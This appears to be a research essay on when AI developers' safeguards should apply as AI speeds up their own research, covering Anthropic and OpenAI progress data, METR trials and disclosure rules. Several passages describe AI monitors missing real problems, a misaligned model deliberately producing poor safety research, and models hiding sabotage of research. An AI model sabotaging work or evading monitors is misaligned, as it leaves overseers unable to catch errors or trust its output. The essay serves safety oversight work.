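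Future scores should help show whether AI caused the speedup. If a single change in training method caused it, Anthropic's scores would keep rising at the new steady rate or slow down again. If AI did, progress should keep accelerating as models take over more of the research, and other companies with similar models should follow.

Another explanation is that much of the rise came from one unusually large model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump at Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. A company can train a bigger model only occasionally, so the jump might be temporary, and later models might return to a slower pace as Anthropic's compute use fell back to its usual trend.

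A one-time jump was a stronger explanation in April than it is now. According to Brinsa, METR came to see a lasting change in trend as more plausible because of newer, unreleased models. But a combination of the two still fits the data quite well. When dprkay replotted the scores, they matched a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If that earlier slope is close to METR's baseline, the jump explains roughly a third of the apparent acceleration, and the underlying pace has increased but is well short of double.

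dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its effect on later models. This delay makes it hard to credit Mythos with the scores that came just after it. If research takes six months to reach finished models, the scores of summer 2026 reflect the tools that Anthropic's staff had in the winter, when by their own account AI was making them two to four times as fast.

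### OpenAI's output data

OpenAI is a natural comparison because its researchers adopted agents just as eagerly. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the company's November report on research acceleration should reduce confidence in METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July, and each contributor was changing about eight times as much code as before, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. OpenAI's models weren't far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, a similar speedup should have been visible at OpenAI.

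Anthropic and OpenAI both report roughly an eightfold increase in the amount of code, so if only Anthropic's progress has doubled, that increase can't explain the difference.

The experiment count is less convincing. The restrictions that OpenAI placed on its research systems after the July security incident could have limited the number of experiments regardless of what agents were doing. Researchers might also be running larger or better-chosen experiments. And if faster research takes many months to reach finished models, a surge in agent use that began in July wouldn't appear in OpenAI's capability scores until 2027. Such a delay could explain almost any flat result, so it will be a much weaker explanation if OpenAI's scores still follow their old trend next summer.

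OpenAI's capability scores on the public ECI have followed a roughly straight trend since accelerating in 2024, according to nostalgebraist. But an analysis METR published on November 24 showed a sudden improvement from around March 2026 in OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described the model that ended this period, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also make use of chips it had accumulated in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but considers it the explanation that others need to beat.

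If gw is right, a developer's progress can speed up abruptly for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research, as may have happened at Anthropic in late 2025. Both companies' triggers require a judgment about the cause, which in such cases can take longer than measuring the speedup.

Nothing measured so far at either company would have met OpenAI's trigger. Its lagging indicator requires a 5× pace, and the top of METR's range for Anthropic is 2.9×. An acceleration like Anthropic's could continue at OpenAI for years without meeting the trigger.

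### How long the delay was

The length of the delay at Anthropic depends on when AI began to speed up the company's research. The table gives three possible starting points, with the time from each to Anthropic's determination on November 10, 2026. The last column assumes a pace of 1.9× throughout.

| Starting point | Calendar months | Progress made, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: the trend changes | 13 | 25 |
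| April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 | 13 |
| Mid-July 2026: Anthropic's private estimate is just below 2× | 4 | 7 |

Thirteen months is too long if reasoning training or some other ordinary improvement caused the change in October 2025, because there would have been little AI-driven acceleration to detect then. Four months is probably too short, since the pace must have been rising for some time before Anthropic could estimate it at nearly double. Seven months, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, is a rough compromise. Staff had access to the model before the announcement, so counting from their first use would give a somewhat longer delay.

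Measurement error explains only part of this. With a new score every two months, a doubling takes about six months to become statistically clear, and Anthropic's first direct analysis came six months after the trend changed. A rule that applied whenever the company couldn't rule out a doubling would have applied in April. For most of the following seven months, Anthropic's estimates were close to the threshold, and the company was deciding whether the rise was large enough, whether it would last and whether AI had caused it.

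Some of that caution was reasonable, because a new training method, rather than AI improving itself, might have set off a trigger that applied in April. But a doubled pace halves the time available to test each generation, whatever the cause, so a developer worried about testing time has less reason to wait until the cause is known.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to the public the day before its determination, so even the shortest of the three delays was long enough to finish and release a new top model.

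## Whether a developer's adoption choices should decide when safeguards apply

If Anthropic's staff had used the same models less in 2026, the company would probably have progressed more slowly and made its determination later, even though the models would have been just as capable. Whether this is a flaw in the trigger depends on which harms the safeguards should prevent.

### The argument and the reply

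The case for calling it a flaw has three steps:

1. Realized acceleration depends on a model's potential, on adoption, on the computing power available for experiments, and on the research staff.
2. The developer controls adoption, computing power and staffing.
3. The developer therefore controls when a trigger based on realized acceleration applies.

Cotra's simple model of research indicates roughly how much these choices matter. In that model, a developer with L times its former research labor and C times its former chips for experiments moves at (1 + √(L × C)) / 2 times its former overall pace. Suppose a new AI model lets each researcher who uses it do 12 times as much, the figure from Anthropic's informal polls in October.

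| What the developer does | L | C | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model to everyone | 12 | 1 | 2.2× |
| Gives it to half the staff | 6.5 | 1 | 1.8× |
| Gives it to everyone, but moves a third of the experiment chips to serving customers | 12 | 0.67 | 1.9× |
| Gives it to everyone, but cuts half the staff | 6 | 1 | 1.7× |

All four developers have the same model, but only the first would meet a 2× trigger. The one that cut its staff would have half as many people to check the AI's work, yet it would be the furthest from the trigger.

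A developer can use this control only to hold realized acceleration below a model's potential, not to push it above. The control is also weaker under the companies' actual policies, because Anthropic can act on a pace of progress it expects, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have a separate capability test that doesn't depend on use. Anthropic lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". It first describes automated research by what AI systems "can" do and mentions the pace of progress only in the detailed test. The argument therefore applies mainly to models that could speed up research a lot but couldn't replace the whole research staff. The best models of 2026 seem to fit this description.

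Defenders of these triggers can accept all of this and reply that a trigger should work this way. On their view, the danger is fast progress, and a model that nobody uses for research causes none. A speed limit likewise applies to how fast people drive, not how fast their cars could go. A developer that rations its model to stay below the trigger has slowed down, which is much of what the safeguards would have achieved.

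Forethought proposed a speed limit on AI development in its 2025 research note. A developer would work out how fast it could safely improve its models with its current procedures and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Forethought's reasons mostly concern the actual speed of progress. When progress is faster, a developer has to repeat its tests more often and get outside approval more quickly, and employees have less time to speak up if the company is breaking its own policy. These problems don't get worse while a company's research continues at its ordinary pace.

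The reply is convincing for harms that come from speed itself. Five cases help to show which harms those are.

### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models that could triple the pace of research. Alder uses its model throughout its research, and its pace triples. Birch's staff mostly use theirs to summarize meetings, and its pace rises to 1.2×. Each company used to finish a generation of models every twenty weeks and needs six weeks to test one. Birch still has nearly seventeen weeks between generations, but Alder now has less than seven, which leaves almost no time to fix any problems the tests find.

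The reply is right about two safeguards, oversight and limits on pace. Only Alder needs a limit on its pace. Oversight is also needed mainly at Alder, because agents there write the code that trains the next model, while Birch has little AI-written work to check. A trigger based on potential alone would make Birch slow down or build a large monitoring system for agents it barely runs.

It is wrong about security, because Birch's weights are worth as much to a thief as Alder's. Birch could also reach Alder's position by making just one decision.

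### A model held back, then given to everyone

Now suppose Birch finished its model on January 1, kept it to a small team for six months with no noticeable effect on its pace, and gave it to everyone on July 1 with all the tools ready. Its pace then tripled. A trigger that requires two years of progress in one year would apply on the following January 1, because Birch would have made six months of progress in the first half of the year and 18 months in the second. If Birch watched the slope of its benchmark scores instead, the rise would become clear in about November. A trigger based on the model's potential could have applied when the model was finished, a year before the two-years-in-one trigger.

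The reply is right that the harm comes from realized speed, and nothing went too fast before July. But nothing in the realized speed showed that a jump was coming, and Birch can't build a monitoring system or train reviewers in the time it takes to give its staff access. The safeguards have to be ready on the day of the rollout, so Birch has to base the decision to prepare them on what the model could do.

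A developer can reduce the problem by widening access in stages. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic first limited deployment of Model 2, the internal model it doesn't plan to release, to places with better controls. This was sensible, although the review before that deployment was much shorter than a full one and relied mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Forethought suggests using the limited-access stage to measure a model's potential. If a model passes a test of research ability but the developer doubts that it would speed up research much, the developer could pause, give the model to a few employees, and run a randomized trial and a survey of its effect on their work. If the developer then went ahead, it would revisit the decision every month for six months.

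Model 2 also shows that a general capability measure can miss a change in a model's potential to do research. On AECI, the model was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Anthropic's CoBench test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved, and there Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

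### Stolen weights

Suppose someone steals Birch's little-used model and uses it throughout their own research. The damage would depend on the model's potential and on the thief's chips and staff, so Birch's 1.2× doesn't help predict it. Forethought is particularly worried about theft by a state. The world might need to pause AI development if nobody has found a reliable way to align more capable models, and a pause would be extremely difficult to coordinate if an incautious state already had the weights. Forethought therefore wants security strong enough to stop both a well-resourced state and the developer's own best AI.

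Wider adoption somewhat raises the chance of theft, because a model that every employee and thousands of agents can reach gives an attacker more ways in than one that ten people use on a few machines. But an attacker can steal the weights from the day training ends. If the risk of theft is 1% a month, a developer that goes two years without meeting the trigger has about a one in five chance of having a model stolen in that time.

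Anthropic's policy handles this case badly. Anthropic expects a developer at the automated research threshold to need security at roughly RAND's level 4, but Birch's model might never reach that threshold, because it is too weak to replace a research staff and Birch uses it too little to double the pace. The policy is better designed for new chemical and biological weapons, where it recommends similar security once a model could stand in for scarce human experts, however rarely anyone uses it that way.

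Customers, as well as thieves, could use the model fully. If Birch sells access, rival developers can use the model to speed up their own research, and Birch's pace would not reflect that acceleration. Mowshowitz lists concern about accelerating others as one plausible reason for keeping Model 2 internal. Decisions about selling a model, like decisions about securing it, should depend on the model's potential.

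### Automation that only keeps the pace constant

AI can also take over most of the research without making it any faster. Cotra points out that easy ideas run out sooner when progress speeds up, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. If a developer stops hiring, AI's contribution can similarly have to grow to maintain the old pace.

Suppose the labor needed to keep the pace constant doubles every year, the number of researchers stays the same, and AI supplies the difference. AI does 50% of the work after one year, 88% after three and 97% after five. The pace never changes, so a trigger based on pace is never met, even though people end up doing very little of the research.

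A yearly doubling isn't an extreme assumption. In Davidson and Houlden's model, if r is at its median of 1.2 and doubling research labor raises the pace by 23%, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to about triple its research labor every year to keep doubling its software efficiency every six months. New chips would reduce the labor needed.

Anthropic deliberately left this case out when it added a second baseline in version 3.4. The capability test may not help either, because a model that does 97% of the work might be unable to do the other 3%, and then it couldn't replace the whole research staff.

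The reply is right that this developer doesn't need a limit on its pace, because it still has twenty weeks between generations. But it may lose control over its own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by leaving fewer people to check the work, reducing their detailed knowledge of the code, and giving them more to check. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs, a company can watch them continuously in a way its staff wouldn't tolerate, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to review it. But as Chan and colleagues note, a company might use that time to improve capabilities instead.

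People can read only a small share of the work that Anthropic's internal models do. By Mowshowitz's account, AI monitors screen the models' activity and pass on what looks most worrying, and researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week. An intermediate filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. If agents did ten times as much work and researchers still read 50 transcripts, the share they read would fall to a tenth of its current level, whether the company's pace of progress had doubled or stayed the same.

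For this harm, the best guide is how much of the research AI does. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. In the example, AI would pass that threshold just after the first year.

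It is hard to tell how closely the case describes the present. The industry's steady ECI trend is what one would expect if agents were making up for harder ideas. Mowshowitz considers a similar explanation for why Anthropic's speedup looked so modest in August, but calls it a stretch. Later evidence from Anthropic is against that explanation. The company's scores have risen faster, and METR observed no strong diminishing returns there, according to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's November findings.

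### AI labor spent on safety research

A developer could also direct most of its AI labor to safety. Suppose the first developer in the table, which gave its model to everyone, assigns two thirds of the added labor to safety research. Its labor for capabilities falls from 12 to 4.7 times the former level, and the overall pace falls from 2.2× to 1.6×, which no longer meets a 2× trigger.

Forethought recommends roughly this division. It says that once AI can greatly accelerate progress, a developer might commit to using more than twice as much internal inference compute on alignment as on capabilities, with exceptions if everybody agrees that alignment is solved or if a less cautious rival is about to pull ahead. Forethought is less sure of this measure than of any other in the note, partly because alignment work can be hard to separate from capabilities work. For example, a method that makes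 a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

In this case, the developer's control over the trigger looks like an advantage. The developer can stay below the threshold by doing more safety research, which means new models don't arrive much faster and the developer may understand them better. A trigger based on potential acceleration would not take that choice into account.

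Still, the developer could reassign the agents to capabilities in an afternoon, and the pace would jump as it did at Birch. The developer's model weights need the same protection as before. AI-written safety research may also need closer checking than any other work, because the developer relies on it to judge its models. The first item on Anthropic's list of ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe is deliberately poor safety research. Chan and colleagues say safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehavior. A developer could therefore produce a great deal of safety research and make much less progress than it appears to. Unlike a trigger based on the pace of capabilities, one based on AI's share of the work would cover that research.

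### Matching triggers to harms

The cases involve three harms, each of which depends on something different.

| Harm | What it mainly depends on | Safeguard | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else uses the model to speed up their own research | Potential acceleration | Security, limits on release | A test of what the model could do |
| AI's errors or sabotage go unnoticed | How much of the research AI does, and with what access | Logs, monitoring, human review | AI's share of the work |
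| New models arrive faster than people can test them | Realized acceleration | Limits on pace | Measured or expected pace, whatever the cause |

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to base safety and security measures on what AI can do, while letting measures to help workers wait for observed effects such as lost jobs. This supports basing security on potential, but potential alone is too simple a basis for oversight. A company can't review AI-written code that doesn't exist, and a very capable model has few opportunities to sabotage training systems that nobody has connected it to.

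Anthropic ties stronger security, complete logs and assessments of Claude's behavior to a single research threshold. This is simple, but any single test will trigger some of these measures late and others early. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage is closer to what the table suggests, because it accounts for how AI systems are used.

The harms also affect one another. If a developer's progress speeds up, each decision about the next model can lead to a larger jump in capability, so a mistake in AI-written work matters more. Monitoring takes months to build, so a test of potential is a useful signal to start preparing for all three harms. Alder and Birch should both have a monitoring system designed and tested, but only Alder needs to run it at full scale.

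### Whether developers would hold back on purpose

For now, competition makes developers unlikely to deliberately under-use their models in research. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, argues that early access to powerful models, large budgets for running them and practiced ways of working could give developers a growing advantage, though nobody has measured its size. A developer that kept a model out of its own research would give up that advantage. In return, Anthropic would avoid some reporting, an outside review and a conditional promise to delay. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, even as it kept Model 2 from the public. OpenAI has more reason to under-use a model, because reaching its Critical level would halt development, but it would have to give up research at five times the old pace.

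A developer just above the threshold could try something less drastic. In the table's model, withholding the AI from a little over a quarter of the staff would slow the pace from 2.2× to 2×, a loss of only about a tenth. In practice, estimates of the pace are too rough for a developer to hit that target so precisely.

Rewording a trigger is also easier than giving up research. Mowshowitz expects a leading developer whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects developers to act on a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If both predictions are right, a developer has little reason to limit its use of its models just to avoid meeting the trigger as worded.

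The most likely reason for deliberate under-use is caution. OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems, and Anthropic began with limited use of Model 2. Such decisions can delay a trigger based on the pace of research, but discouraging them would be perverse, because while the restrictions last, they also reduce the amount of AI-written work and the number of people who can access the model.

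Unplanned slow adoption is much more common than deliberate restriction, and it delays the trigger just as much. If half of a company's researchers don't use a model, the pace in the table is 1.8× whether a manager forbade it or they never learned how. Agent use was very uneven even among OpenAI's researchers. Chan and colleagues also caution that progress on benchmarks may not translate directly into productivity.

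Deliberate and unintentional delay need different remedies. A company that holds back on purpose knows roughly what its model could do, and an employee could report the plan. A company that is just slow to adopt has no plan to report, and it may honestly underestimate its model because it has never seen it used well. Its adoption can also rise quickly without anyone deciding on a rollout, for instance when a better tool spreads from team to team. The resulting jump in pace could be as large as Birch's, but there would be no set date, like July 1, by which to have the safeguards ready.

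## What follows when a developer does not measure

A developer can also delay a trigger without changing how its staff work, by measuring its progress badly or not at all. Suppose three companies each report that they have observed no doubling in the pace of their research:

- Cedar estimates its speedup at 1.2×, with a 95% interval of 1.0× to 1.4×.
- Elm estimates 1.7×, with an interval of 0.9× to 2.5×.
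- Hazel has never checked.

All three reports are true, but only Cedar has ruled out a doubling. A trigger that requires observed acceleration applies to none of the three developers, so it treats Hazel, which does not know whether a doubling has occurred, the same way as Cedar.

In a thread about Claude Opus 4.5 that wunan quotes, a critic complained that Anthropic gave very little evidence to rule out an imminent and dramatic acceleration, even though the model had nearly saturated the company's tests of AI research.

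In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR accepted the report's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR was reassured partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in a key field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that the public had been using for three months, but it would be very weak evidence about a model that only the developer's staff could use.

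### Who has to prove what

Under a trigger that requires observed acceleration, safeguards apply only if the evidence shows that acceleration has reached the threshold. Under the opposite rule, they would apply unless the evidence ruled that out. The table compares the two rules at a 2× threshold for a developer with a true pace of 2.5×, who needs the safeguards, and one with a true pace of 1.2×, who doesn't. Showing a doubling or ruling one out requires an estimate at least two standard errors from 2×.

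| Standard error of the estimate | At 2.5×, chance of showing a doubling | At 1.2×, chance of failing to rule one out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 66% |
| 1 | 7% | 88% |
| No measurement | 0% | 100% |

If safeguards apply only once there is proof that the pace of AI research has doubled, a developer that measures badly will probably avoid them even when the true speedup is 2.5×. If they instead apply until the developer rules out a doubling, a developer that measures badly will have to keep safeguards it doesn't need, which gives it a good reason to measure well.

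Under the opposite rule, a developer at 1.2× would face unnecessary safeguards about one time in three if its estimate had a standard error of about 0.33, the size implied by METR's interval for Anthropic. A company with fewer models to compare would face them more often.

Anthropic has applied safeguards against another risk before establishing that they were needed. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Its policy on research acceleration falls between requiring safeguards until the risk is ruled out and requiring them only once it is established, because the company must address the question in its Risk Reports but can choose how precisely to answer it.

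A milder rule would require a developer to measure its pace on a fixed schedule and to a stated precision, and would apply safeguards if it didn't. Hazel would then have to choose between measuring and adopting the safeguards, while Cedar could continue as before.

### Choices that change the result

Even a developer that measures regularly has a lot of freedom in how it describes its progress. Suppose its models improved at 12 points a year until the end of June and have improved at 24 points a year since then. On December 31, it could truthfully describe the change in any of the following ways.

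| Choice | Higher result | Lower result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The slow year before the rise, 12 points: 2× | The best earlier year, 16 points: 1.5× |
| Period | The last six months: 2× | The whole calendar year, 18 points: 1.5× |
| Attribution | The whole increase, because AI plausibly caused much of it: 2× | Only AI's share, which analysts put at 60%: 1.6× |
| Metric | Staff estimates of their own speedup: 4× | Experiments per researcher: 1.3× |

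Each row changes only one choice. If the developer compares the whole year with its best earlier year and counts only AI's share, the result is about 1.1×. Another careful analyst could report 2× from the same scores.

Each option is defensible. A slow baseline year exaggerates the later rise, and an unusually good one hides it. A shorter measurement period catches a change sooner but is noisier. If the pace doubled in the middle of this year, a developer that measured only whole calendar years would report 1.5× this December and wouldn't see the doubling until next December, 18 months after it happened. Attribution is the hardest choice to check because it depends heavily on judgment, as METR's estimate for Anthropic did.

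A developer that uses surveys must also choose what to ask and how to summarize the answers. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers what percentage speedup they get from AI, and also how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Someone could answer "100%" to the first question and "not at all" to the second without contradiction. Even with a single question, the choice between median and mean matters, as it did in the Opus 4.5 survey.

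A developer can remove much of this freedom by publishing its baseline, metric, schedule and attribution rule before it knows the results. It will still have to revise them when models saturate a benchmark, but it can then report results under both the old and new versions for a while.

### METR's trials of programmers with and without AI

Surveys are easy to run, but their answers can be badly wrong. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long the work took.

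Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. A company relying on their later estimate would have reported a 1.25× speedup, but their measured speed in the trial was 0.84× their speed without AI.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with better tools. METR (2026) reports the results in a February update covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial.

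| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the update as proof of an 18% speedup. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

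The trial had trouble because developers had come to like using AI. Some refused to take part if they might have to work without it, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Others ran agents in the background while doing something else, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

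One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine ordinary ones that take 4 hours each, or 3.6 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 34.4, a saving of 39%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

This kind of trial therefore becomes less reliable as AI becomes more useful, and it tends to underestimate acceleration. This is dangerous if safeguards are triggered only by observed acceleration, because an underestimate can delay them.

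Surveys seem to err the other way. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. March 2025 falls within the period when the original trial found a slowdown. The comparison is loose because the two studies involved different people, and the survey measured the perceived value of work while the trial measured its speed. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, and METR thinks this may be because they had the earlier gap between perception and measurement in mind.

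These results don't establish the speedup inside a frontier developer, because the trials covered open-source programming and a lot of AI research is waiting for chips or deciding what to try. But they are a good reason to use at least two methods, one that tends to overestimate the speedup and one that tends to underestimate it. If a trial found 1.3× and a survey found 3×, the true speedup would probably be between them.

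### The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Some measure what models could do, and others what models are doing inside a company. The table describes eight of them.

| Metric | What it would reveal | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people, AI, and people working with AI on research tasks | Whether people still add anything | High cost; results depend on the tasks |
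| Computing power needed to reach a fixed benchmark score | How fast methods are improving | Doesn't identify the cause |
| How researchers spend their time, tracked by software | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI | Privacy; time spent isn't output |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Whether AI is influencing the direction of research | Staff may understate it |
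| Defects in AI-written work, grouped by level of human review | Whether review is keeping up | Some defects escape notice |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight the models need | Models may hide them |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Whether AI is replacing labor | Chip prices also affect it |
| What AI may do without human approval | How much autonomy the company allows | Permission isn't the same as use |

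Several of these measurements would reveal automation even if it only kept the pace of progress constant, because researchers would still shift their time toward checking AI, and computing power would take up a growing share of the budget.

Chan and colleagues consider the metrics most useful in combination. If AI played a larger part in major decisions, it might simply have become a better adviser. But if defects in AI-written work were also rising, the company would have serious reason for concern.

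They also rate how sensitive each metric is to disclose. The ratings suggest that companies can publish benchmark results and staff surveys without revealing much, and many already do. Companies have far more reason to hide AI's role in major decisions, defects that got past reviewers and attempts at sabotage. These would reveal more about how research is going, so voluntary disclosure will tend to favor the less informative measures.

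Chan and colleagues recommend that developers report some of the more sensitive figures to governments confidentially, potentially as industry-wide totals. Such totals would help a government follow the general trend, but they can't be used to trigger safeguards at a single company. If one developer tripled its pace while four others stayed at 1×, the average would be 1.4×.

### What the law requires

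In September, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. It promised to keep reporting "even without such a requirement". In a separate policy document, OpenAI asks governments to develop common ways to measure this progress. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI do not explicitly require a developer to measure how much AI is speeding up its research.

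SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, they must also send the state a summary of each assessment. The law defines catastrophic risk by the outcomes of a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a faster pace of research doesn't qualify by itself.

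Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so the developer has an enforceable duty to measure research acceleration only if its framework promises to do so. The law could therefore make developers more careful to keep specific promises but also more reluctant to make them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended it to follow California's approach closely, and it appears to leave the same gap.

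The EU code comes closest to a duty to measure. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for serious risks. That gives them a reason to test whether a model could speed up AI research, but they can do so without measuring how fast their own research is going.

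In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from the company to a committee of the British Parliament, White (2026) writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Regulators couldn't enforce such a limit without agreeing on how to measure speed, so a duty to measure would have to come with the limit or before it.

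### Outside assessors and what they may publish

In the meantime, developers have voluntarily begun to let outsiders check their work. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team's six members have company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risk.

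A developer can remove evidence from an outside study, as Anthropic did with METR's November study. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data.

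The arrangement is still much better than none. METR read the private report and was able to quote it, which is the only reason the public knows that Anthropic thought it might have passed 2× in the summer. If mentioning redactions had been forbidden, readers might also have assumed that the published evidence was all the evidence.

OpenAI now hosts outside assessors too, and it also limits what they may publish. METR (2025) describes an earlier assessment of OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss models. OpenAI reviewed METR's text before publication and asked METR to remove a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR didn't change its conclusions. But the reference was part of its discussion of how OpenAI responded to a request for clearer criteria for its Preparedness thresholds, so readers lost some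 evidence about how the company was defining its triggers.

Outside assessors also can't replace measurements that a developer never took. They can reanalyze benchmark scores and interview staff, as METR did, but they can't obtain last year's results from a survey that nobody ran. If a company never invites assessors in, no outside assessor will be there to notice what data is missing.

### Reasons for holding back

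Anthropic has already turned down a request from Parliament because it was concerned about speeding up rivals. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked for METR's report without redactions. White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

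Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, arguing that commercial sensitivity may justify keeping material from the public but doesn't prevent confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee. The letter gives Anthropic until December 11 to provide a copy confidentially.

Byrne is right that publication and disclosure are different. Anthropic has already shown the evidence to METR, so it evidently believes some outsiders can keep a secret. Its caution is still understandable, because every additional reader makes a leak more likely and other parliaments could ask for the same material. It could reduce the risk by letting a few technical advisers read the report on its premises, without handing over a copy.

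Publishing a speedup of 1.9× with its confidence interval would give rivals very little they could use, but a chart linking a jump in scores to a particular change in training could be quite valuable to them. Analysts need that second kind of evidence to separate AI's contribution from that of ordinary discoveries. A trigger that depends on attributing progress to AI will therefore tend to require a company's most closely guarded information, while one that depends only on the total pace of progress would require much less of it.

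Secrecy also hinders the science of measuring risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before researchers have settled methods for measuring the risk that AI escapes human control. If only a handful of assessors see the evidence, few others can find mistakes in their methods or improve on them. The same is true of research acceleration. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion is most useful for evidence of that kind.

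A developer worried about trade secrets or competition can measure how much AI speeds up its research without publishing the result. The lost research time is a reason not to measure, but a developer with many researchers would lose little by running a good trial. Suppose 40 researchers spend half their time without AI for four weeks, and AI normally makes them three times as productive. Those 80 researcher-weeks would produce a third of their usual output, a loss equal to about 53 researcher-weeks of AI-assisted work. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is about 0.1% of a year's research. The company could also assign tasks itself, so researchers couldn't keep the tasks that AI does best out of the trial.

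Such a trial would measure researchers' productivity rather than the pace of progress, and the company would have to repeat it as its models improved. To measure pace, it would still need benchmark scores over time. A frontier developer already collects most of these scores when it tests each new model, so the main extra work is analyzing them regularly.

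## Triggers that act earlier, and what they cost

In the hypothetical calendar used earlier, a developer finishes Model A on January 1, 2027, the pace of its research doubles on March 1, and a trigger based on observed acceleration applies on December 1. A developer could replace or supplement that trigger with several others, which the table places on the same calendar.

| Alternative | When it would act | Main weakness |
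|---|---|---|
| A forecast of the model's effect | Before January 1 | Forecasts are often badly wrong |
| Duties that apply to every new model | January 1 | The developer pays even when a model changes little |
| A test of what the model could do | January 1 | Tests get too easy, and real work is messier |
| A trial with a small group of staff | About February 1 | The group has little time to adapt |
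| A usage signal | About March 1 | Activity isn't progress |
| A lower threshold for observed pace | About October 1 | Noise, and sudden jumps |

The developer fixes the methods for Model B on April 1. Every alternative except the lower threshold would therefore act while the developer could still change how it trains B.

### Tests of research ability

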